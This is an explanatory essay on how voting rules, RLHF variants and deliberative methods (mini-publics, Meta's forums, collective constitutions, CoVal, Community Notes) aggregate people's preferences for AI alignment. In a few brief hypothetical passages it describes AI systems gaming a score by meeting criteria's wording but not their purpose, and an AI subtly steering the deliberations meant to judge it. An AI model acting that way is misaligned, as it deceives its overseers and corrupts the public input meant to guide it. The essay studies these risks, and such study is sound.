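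Maximal lotteries can also satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions when chance is allowed. Removing the smaller car park would not change the result for the depot, and neither would adding an exact copy of any option. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies, however close to the original, can still change the probabilities. Researchers developed Nash learning partly to serve people with different preferences, but in the depot example it gives the majority everything it wants and the neighbours nothing.

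The council could instead choose whatever is best for the worst-off group. The neighbours rate the venue at 1 and both groups rate the car park at 4, so the car park wins. This protects people from a serious loss, but it requires comparable ratings and gives people a strong reason to exaggerate. If the council applies the rule to individuals, one music lover can make the venue win by rating both car parks at 0. If it applies the rule to each group's average rating, 42 of the 55 music lovers would have to do this, but somebody has to decide who belongs to which group.

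*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) confirms that annotators can gain by lying under MaxMin-RLHF, a training method based on the worst-off annotators. Under another method, which maximises a cautious estimate of total benefit, one dishonest annotator can do unlimited damage in the worst case. She disagrees with everyone else and gains a large influence over the result by claiming to care enormously about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody.

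If the council draws one resident at random and gives her what she wants, residents have no incentive to lie. A resident's answer matters only if the council draws her name, and she then gets whatever she asked for. The venue would win 55% of the time and the car park 45%. Gibbard (1977) analysed rules of this kind in *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance*. If people may have any preferences over three or more options, drawing one person at random, with fixed chances for each person, is the only kind of rule that never rewards lying and always picks an option that everyone ranks first whenever there is one.

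| Rule | Result for the depot | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean rating | Venue | People with strong feelings, if there are enough of them |
| Borda score | Car park | Supporters of options that few people rank low |
| Maximal lottery | Venue | A majority that prefers one option to every rival |
| Best for the worst-off group | Car park | The group that would otherwise lose most |
| A random person's favourite | Venue 55%, car park 45% | Every group, in proportion to its size |

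A random draw is easier to accept when it happens many times. A chatbot that answers thousands of people can give each group's favourite answer its share of conversations, but the city has only one empty depot and would draw only once. The draw also gives every extreme view a chance of winning. If one resident in 100 wanted to burn the depot down, the rule would have a 1% chance of choosing arson, even if everyone else was horrified.

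### How much a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average benefit a method can lose when it learns only from people's choices between options. The paper measures each person's benefit from an answer on a scale from 0 to 1, then divides the highest average benefit a chatbot could have provided by the average the trained chatbot provides. A training method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all possible populations. For the depot, the ratio is 5.95 / 4, or about 1.5, if the council uses the Borda score.

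Gölz and colleagues assume that people choose more consistently when they care more about the choice. They apply the Bradley–Terry formula to each person, but replace the gap between the two answers' scores with η times the difference in how much the answers benefit that person. A larger η means more consistent choices. At η = 4.6, a person choosing between the best and worst possible answers would pick the worst 1% of the time.

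Even unlimited comparisons of this kind don't reveal which option has the highest average rating. Suppose 19% of residents badly need a night bus and rate it at 10 and a new fountain at 0. The other 81% rate the fountain at 1 and the bus at 0. At η = 4.6, those who need the bus choose it 99% of the time, and the others choose the fountain 61% of the time. The first group cares ten times as much as the second, but its choices are only about four times as far from an even split. Each option therefore wins about half the comparisons, although the bus has a mean rating of 1.9 and the fountain only 0.8. The comparisons would look the same if 19% badly needed the fountain and the rest slightly preferred the bus, but the fountain would then have the higher mean.

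If the list contained hundreds of options like the fountain, no rule could do much better than guess which one was the night bus. Gölz and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that, when each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

This limit is 2.34 at η = 4.6. Nash learning matches it exactly, so with enough comparisons it provides at least 43% of the best possible average benefit in any population. RLHF has a weaker guarantee. If nothing restricts how far training can change the chatbot, RLHF's distortion at η = 4.6 is more than 2.34 and at most 5.5. Developers normally restrict the change, and RLHF can then do far worse. The table shows how the distortion grows when η is large.

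| Setting | Nash learning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on changing the chatbot | About η/2 | At least about η, at most proportional to η² |
| Limited change | About η/2 | Can grow exponentially with η |
| Limited change, and the two answers in a pair not drawn independently | About η/2 | No upper bound |

The exponential case depends on a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the chatbot can give. Suppose 4,999 people out of 5,000 rate a brilliant answer at 10, a mediocre one at 1 and a useless one at 0. The remaining person rates the useless answer at 10 and the other two at 0. Almost every comparison involves the brilliant answer. But the original chatbot hardly ever writes that answer, and the limit on training prevents this from changing much, so in practice the chatbot must choose between the other two.

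The mediocre and useless answers both nearly always lose to the brilliant one. If people choose very consistently, at η = 10, the useless answer loses slightly less often than the mediocre one, because the only person who likes it reliably picks it. If people also hardly ever compare the mediocre and useless answers directly, the reward model gives the useless one a higher score. RLHF then steers the chatbot toward an answer with an average rating of 0.002 instead of one rated about 1. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it compares the answers the chatbot can give.

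Gölz and colleagues don't know whether RLHF can lose this much when people compare answers drawn from the original chatbot. They see a risk for Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by a calculation like the one in RLHF and shows new and highly ranked models more often. In theory, this sampling could rank a model first even though another would be far more useful to the average user, but they don't show that this has happened.

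Low distortion also doesn't make a rule fair. In the depot example, Nash learning chooses the option with the highest average, so it loses nothing by this measure, but the neighbours still can't sleep. Gölz and colleagues say a high average is necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population.

### Testing the rules on real preferences

A worst case may be rare in practice. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, therefore compared rules using choices that people had made in earlier studies. These people had chosen which patient should get a kidney, which organisation should get donated food, which of two chatbot answers was better, or which group should survive in a trolley problem. The researchers described the options using between 5 and 20 features, such as a patient's years on the waiting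 list, and estimated how much each person cared about each feature. They could then calculate how each person would fare under each rule.

They found that following a randomly chosen person's preferences produced substantially less total benefit than the best possible decisions would have.

| Decision | Benefit lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
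| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss was smaller where majorities were larger. In theory, a random draw can lose almost everything, for example when a small group has very strong preferences and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. That pattern didn't arise in these data. People choosing patients or food recipients mostly agreed on which features counted in an option's favour but disagreed on how much. The random draw also spread benefits more evenly than the other rules when people's choices were very consistent. A city might accept a 16% loss in exchange for an even spread and honest answers, but a 42% loss would be much harder to justify.

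RLHF, the random draw and even the rule that maximised total benefit would each have left some of the 2,387 people who judged chatbot answers worse off than a chatbot that chose between answers by tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues then maximised total benefit while guaranteeing each person a minimum benefit. Average benefit declined as they raised that minimum, and most of the decline came from protecting a small number of people.

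Such a floor is a compromise between averaging and giving absolute priority to the worst off. If the council ruled out any option that a group rated below 2, it would reject the venue and build the car park, but with a floor of 1 it would build the venue. Whether the neighbours lose sleep therefore depends on who sets the floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that floors and voting weights give power to whoever chooses them. They add that RLHF already assigns weights through developers' choice of annotators, and that their method at least makes the consequences visible.

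They assume that a person's total benefit is a weighted sum of the features. When they allowed more complicated preferences, the model predicted choices about kidneys slightly better, but treating those preferences as weighted sums lost only about 1% of the benefit. The assumption is harder to check for chatbot answers, because 15 features may leave out much of what people care about in writing.

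### Votes on more than the chatbot's answers

Most of this research concerns the last stage of training, after developers have decided what to build. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a few people now make most of the important decisions about AI systems and that everyone affected should have a say in them. People could help decide whether to build a system, which data it learns from, what it optimises and how well it must perform before release.

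For a numerical threshold, Bachmann and colleagues suggest using the median. Suppose five groups of residents propose maximum error rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10% for the city's assistant. The median is 3%. The group that wants 1% can't lower the median by demanding 0%, but it could lower an average from 4.2% to 4%. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that people might rank the options in any order, whereas a group that wants 1% will presumably prefer 3% to 5%.

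Bachmann and colleagues also propose using the properties of voting rules to test finished systems. A tester could remove one resident's preferences, rerun the assistant and count how often she would have preferred the result without her participation. Another test compares the assistant's answers with those it would give if it ignored everybody. If everyone prefers the answers that ignore them, consulting people has made things worse. Some tests are easy to pass for the wrong reason. For example, a system that ignores all its users would pass a test of equal treatment.

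Real reward models can fail to rank an answer higher even when every annotator prefers it. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes earlier work that adapted a classical voting rule to restricted reward models to guarantee properties like this one. An and Du warn that violations can go unnoticed when developers instead train a system to satisfy a property approximately. For example, a program may look for lies that would benefit a voter and penalise the system for each one it finds. If the program searches poorly, the system will appear to reward honesty when it doesn't.

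### Who votes, and on what

A voting rule can only choose among the options on the ballot. It can't choose a religious reply that a chatbot never wrote, or a soundproofed venue that a council never listed, even though the venue might please nearly everyone. Whoever writes the list can therefore exclude the best compromise.

Who votes can matter as much as how votes are counted. The depot survey covered 100 residents, 45 of whom lived next door. If all 100,000 residents voted and most liked the idea of a venue, the neighbours would have almost no influence. A vote limited to people on the street might block a venue that thousands would love. Bachmann and colleagues note that people with more at stake may deserve more weight, which conflicts with the usual practice of weighting all votes equally. They want the public to decide these weights too, perhaps through a council with expert advice.

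Training a chatbot with a method from voting theory doesn't make its annotators an electorate. They are often paid to judge which answer is better, and the users the chatbot will affect may never be asked. Developers have made little use of explicit voting rules in deployed systems, so most of the evidence comes from proofs, simulations and recalculations of old data. It shows that the choice of rule can change who benefits, but not whether the people who lose would accept the result.

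Voting rules also count the preferences people report, even if those preferences are unstable or uninformed. In the kidney study, people who faced the same choice again changed their answer 6.9% of the time. Others may answer consistently but know little about the subject, and their ballots don't show whether studying it would change their minds. Bachmann and colleagues expect that some decisions will require councils or similar arrangements in which people can learn about the issue and discuss it before they vote.

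## Deliberation as an alternative to measuring sentiment

Supporters of deliberation would guide AI by what people conclude after studying a subject and listening to others who disagree, rather than by measured public sentiment.

One argument for deliberation is that scores and rankings leave out people's reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two groups who disagree about whether free speech or content moderation matters more. Preference data show only that the groups rank the two differently, as they might rank ice cream flavours. In a conversation, one side can explain that open debate helps to find the truth, and the other that abuse threatens people's dignity and safety. They can then examine those reasons and perhaps find a rule that satisfies both. Preference data also mix lasting values with impulses, social pressure and addiction,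 which people may recognise in themselves if they have time to think.

Deliberation can also give an AI system a requirement that it can fully meet, unlike a score to maximise. A system that maximises residents' average mood will keep looking for ways to raise it from 6.2 to 6.3 and beyond, including tricks. If residents instead conclude that the city's assistant must announce a bus cut within a day of the decision, the assistant can comply by announcing it on time. It might still find a loophole, but it has no reason to do more once it has complied.

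### A mini-public for the city's assistant

A mini-public is a small group of people chosen by lot to resemble the population. Its members learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgement. Suppose the council wants a mini-public to decide whether the assistant may hold back bad news until residents are in a better mood.

1. **Selection.** The council writes to 5,000 random addresses and 400 people volunteer. A second draw picks 100 of them who match the city in age, sex, education and district. The council pays them, since otherwise few people with two jobs would come.
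2. **Briefing.** Participants answer a questionnaire, then read the main arguments for and against delaying news. The assistant's engineers and its critics have both checked the text.
3. **Discussion.** Groups of about ten talk the question through with a moderator. They agree on questions for a panel of experts who hold opposing views.
4. **Judgement.** In a deliberative poll, participants answer the same questionnaire again in private. In a citizens' assembly, they write recommendations together and vote on them.
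5. **Response.** If 71 people want prompt notice, the developer has to decide what "prompt" means, write a rule, train or instruct the assistant to follow it, and test whether it does. The developer should also publish its reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s, and Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* counts more than 150 such polls in 50 countries. The method covers the first four steps, but the fifth depends on whoever controls the system.

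### How discussion changed opinions about chatbots

In October 2023 Meta sponsored a deliberative poll on how chatbots should treat their users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals by video. Another 1,108 people answered the questionnaires given before and after the discussions but did not join them. They served as a control group, since opinions can change over a few weeks for other reasons.

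One proposal would have let chatbots use people's past conversations to improve the service without informing them. Opposition grew in all four countries.

| Country | Opposed before | Opposed after | Change in average support beyond the control group's, on a 0–10 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.6% | 56.9% | −1.15 |
| Germany | 49.4% | 62.1% | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | 36.2% | 47.2% | −0.49 |
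| United States | 35.7% | 51.8% | −0.60 |

Average support fell by 0.91 points among the German participants, but it also fell by about 0.45 among Germans who hadn't deliberated. Without this control group, the researchers would have credited the discussions with about twice the effect.

This comparison covered 36 proposals in each country, and 30 of the 144 differences were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation therefore changed opinions on some questions, but on most its effect was too small to detect. The direction of the effect also varied between countries. For example, one proposal would have let people use a chatbot's help in a relationship without telling the other person. In Brazil, participants' average support fell by 0.45 points while the control group's rose by about 0.28. In Germany, support fell by 0.12 points among participants and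 by about 0.57 in the control group, so the discussions seem to have limited the fall there.

The share of participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up, rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in Germany, Spain and the United States, and by 7 in Brazil. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of how opinions change in deliberation, found that the support people expressed during discussions strongly predicted how their group's opinions later shifted. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but new arguments did not strengthen it. This suggests that good reasons persuade people, although articulate speakers may also persuade for other reasons.

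Participant selection was the weakest part of Meta's forum. The polling company YouGov recruited from online panels that people choose to join. About a third of the 16,344 people it interviewed were interested, and fewer than one in ten eventually took part. Weighting corrected for characteristics such as age and education, but not for willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

A larger group of companies has since tried the method: Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes their November 2025 forum, in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to those if the agent had to get the user's approval before finalising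 anything. That condition is much more useful to an engineer than an average approval rating, which would show only that people had mixed feelings.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, trains its models partly on a set of written principles called a "constitution". In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to see what would happen if members of the public wrote the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

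The researchers recruited 1,002 Americans, broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, to use Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They supplied the first 21 statements. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, nonsensical or irrelevant, which left 275.

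Polis sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns, one nearly twice as big as the other. The researchers ranked each statement *s* by its "group-aware consensus", which multiplies together the estimated share of each group *g* that agrees:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 45% of the smaller one support a statement. About 78% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.43. A statement that 75% of each group supports has less overall support but scores higher, at 0.56. This is an example of bridging, which means favouring statements supported by people who usually disagree.

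The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, which requires about 85% support in each of the two groups Polis identified. If Polis had sorted people into three groups, the same score would have required about 90% support in each, so a technical choice about how to group people can affect which principles are included.

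Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. The public's model showed less bias on tests covering nine social dimensions and did equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe them positively where the other model might refuse to answer. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles. The experiment therefore shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but not that the model did what the public wanted.

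Unlike members of a mini-public, the experiment's participants also received no balanced briefing and held no discussions. The researchers screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because their pilot studies had produced poor data without this filter. A mini-public would have taught those people about AI instead.

Anthropic later added a principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts. The Collective Intelligence Project has continued to consult the public, and its *Democracy and AI* reports more than 10,000 participants in six dialogues across over 70 countries in 2025.

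### OpenAI's survey and its scoring guides

The Model Spec sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking. The survey was not a deliberation, because participants didn't read the Model Spec, discuss the prompts with one another or hear from experts.

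OpenAI then had a language model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data, which may partly explain the agreement. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

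Researchers turned the disagreements into proposals, some by reading people's explanations and some with an automated system, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a software vendor's summary, describes three outcomes:

- OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience whatever the politician, party or topic, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people to manipulate them.
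- Many participants favoured more political content tailored to individuals. OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting people on a large scale.
- Many also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already intended to allow this but postponed it until it had better safeguards.

The refusal was reasonable, but it shows how little the survey's participants had to consider. Someone who judges one reply to one user has no reason to think about a campaign that sends a different message to every voter. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged replies without weighing such trade-offs and that it never asked them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. A mini-public could have heard the argument about mass targeting and then accepted or rejected it.

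In January 2026 OpenAI released CoVal, a dataset from the same survey that records some of the reasons behind people's choices. Participants rated criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could write their own (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). After cleaning, the dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. For a question about universal basic income, one criterion was that the reply give arguments on both sides, and another was that the model take a clear stance.

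The researchers also turned the criteria into a score. In the full version, each criterion that a reply satisfies adds

$$\text{mean rating} \times n^{1/4}$$

where *n* is the number of people who rated it. The total is then divided by the highest achievable total. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 6, it adds 6 × 2 = 12. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, it adds 10 × 1 = 10, although nobody else has seen it. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict, which Hitzig and colleagues say often favours the dominant views. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, the full list included a request for relevant Islamic context and the short list didn't.

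When 982 people compared new replies, they preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The score is therefore a useful but rough guide, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that a higher score "is not always better". They present the score as a way to diagnose how models behave. If a developer trained a chatbot to maximise it, the chatbot could learn to satisfy the wording of the criteria but miss their purpose, as with any other reward.

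### Software that looks for common ground

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes statements that a group might endorse. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion in private. A language model drafts several group statements, another model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings to choose one. Members then criticise that statement and the system revises it.

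Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and their opinions tended to move closer together. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly designed to represent the British population. But the human mediators were other participants, not trained professionals, so beating them narrowly is a modest achievement. The members also never talked to each other. Critics point out that they had little chance to develop sympathy for people they disagreed with, and that the machine didn't check whether their claims were true.

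A system that chooses statements by predicted approval may also favour vague ones. "The city should provide fair and affordable services" would please residents who want to keep the number 14 bus and those who want to keep the clinic, but it wouldn't help the council choose between the bus and the clinic.

Community Notes, a feature of X, applies bridging to fact-checking. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. In its basic form, the software predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n* as

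$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is an overall average, *iᵤ* adjusts for how generous the user is, and *fᵤfₙ* accounts for how well the user's viewpoint matches the note's slant. The remaining term, *iₙ*, measures how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint, and the software uses this value to decide whether to show the note.

In a simplified example with μ and *iᵤ* set to zero, 90 left-wing users rate a note 1 and 10 right-wing users rate it 0. The average rating is 0.9, but *iₙ* is 0.5, halfway between the two sides. A note that everyone rates 0.8 has an *iₙ* of 0.8. By design, more left-wing support can't raise the first note's *iₙ*.

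The same feature lets raters gain influence by pretending to be on the other side. Suppose eight supporters of the first note have built up a history of right-wing ratings. When they rate it 1, the average rises only from 0.9 to 0.907, but *iₙ* rises from 0.5 to 0.72. Opponents can use similar methods to block a note. In simulations published in 2025, Truong, Menczer and colleagues found that a coordinated minority of 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes of their choice, and that the algorithm rejected many helpful notes even without an attack.

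Polis has a related weakness because a small group can sharply lower a statement's score. A statement with 95% support in each of two groups would score 0.90. If 60 of 1,000 other accounts voted so strangely that the software treated them as a third group, they could reduce that score to 0.05 by nearly all voting against the statement. Anthropic's recruited sample made this difficult, but it would be easier on an open website. Researchers have also tested bridging in social media feeds, where it reduced hostility slightly.

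### A signal of humanity's will

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposes going beyond occasional consultations to create an ongoing, machine-readable signal of the "will of humanity" that governments, companies and powerful AI systems could all use. It argues that people should choose their own future, and that aiming powerful systems at any other target risks taking that choice away.

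In this proposal, a person's will is their final, deliberate judgements about all possible futures, so far as these determine voluntary actions. Humanity's will is then a table with a row for each person. For a local decision, such as a city's bus routes, a system would use only the rows of the people affected. Software would help people deliberate, collect their judgements and compare possible actions against those judgements.

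The table would preserve disagreements that a mood score hides. But nobody can deliberate about every possible future, so a model would have to predict most of the entries, much as the city's engineers predicted the moods of residents who never answered the survey. A powerful optimiser would then favour actions whose popularity the model overestimated. The system also needs an aggregation rule to turn the table into a decision, such as whether the old depot should become a music venue or a car park. Konya and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the choice of rule open.

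Another problem is that the table records what people want at a given time, and an AI system that talks to them can change what they want. Konya and colleagues hope that better AI will improve deliberation, which will in turn keep the AI better aligned. This could happen, but an AI system would then be helping to run the process by which people judge it. If it subtly favoured its own plans while briefing participants, the signal would record their agreement as humanity's will.

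Maximising such a signal therefore reintroduces most of the problems of a sentiment score, though the inputs are better. It would be safer to use the signal to set limits and check results. For example, a mini-public could set rules for the assistant, and a year later a new one could review what the assistant had done, using briefings the assistant did not help write.

### Objections to deliberation

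A random draw of 100 participants has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on an evenly split question, and a 37% chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 1% of the city. Organisers can reserve places for such groups or consult them separately. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* discusses an objection from the political philosopher Cristina Lafont that larger samples don't answer. If participants change their minds, their conclusions may no longer match the views of people who didn't take part, and those people may not feel represented. Defenders reply that the result shows what the public would probably think if it had the same chance to learn. Since this makes the result useful advice but not consent, there is good reason to publish the arguments and leave the final decision to elected representatives or a public vote.

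Deliberation is also slow. Meta held its forum in October 2023, and the Stanford analysis came out the following April. A council could not convene 100 people every week to approve the wording of the assistant's notices, but it could ask them once what the assistant must never do and leave the wording to staff who follow those rules. Mini-publics therefore suit decisions about principles and limits, which change slowly, much better than they suit the small adjustments that engineers constantly make using ratings.

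Whoever sets the agenda has a great deal of power. Meta chose the four countries, and the proposals were about how chatbots should behave, not whether the company should release them. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points in every country after the event. They may have just learned more about AI, but a company has an interest in briefings with that effect. An advisory committee vetted the materials, which helps. Organisers can also let opponents write part of the briefing, let participants add proposals, and take questions from outside the industry. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll whose proposals came from Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers.

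Using AI to run the discussions would save money, but it creates new ways to steer them. The software in Meta's forum mainly managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet people to speak and intervened when someone was uncivil. Other systems do more. The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) describes DELiberationIO, which questions each user in a Socratic dialogue and which Washington, D.C. used in city proceedings in July 2025. Whoever writes its instructions can influence which beliefs it challenges. Organisers could publish those instructions and randomly assign some groups to human moderators. If those groups reached different conclusions from the AI-moderated ones, the software might be steering people.

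Seeking consensus can hide conflict. Anthropic's method discarded statements that divided the two groups, so the public's constitution offered the least guidance on the most divisive questions. This is acceptable if the aim is to find a shared minimum. On disputed questions, a mini-public can publish a minority report, as courts publish dissenting opinions. A deliberative poll avoids much of the pressure to agree because participants give their final answers privately.

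Finally, developers can ignore the results. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to using such input was "very real", but Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists what participants wanted without naming any product that changed because of it. OpenAI did change its Model Spec, after its own staff decided which changes to accept. A developer could promise in advance to answer every recommendation publicly by a fixed date, or a regulator could require this. Making the recommendations binding would be riskier, since voters can't remove 100 randomly chosen people who make a bad decision. The council might instead agree beforehand to adopt any rule for the assistant that at least 75 of the 100 participants support, unless a majority of councillors vote in public to reject it.
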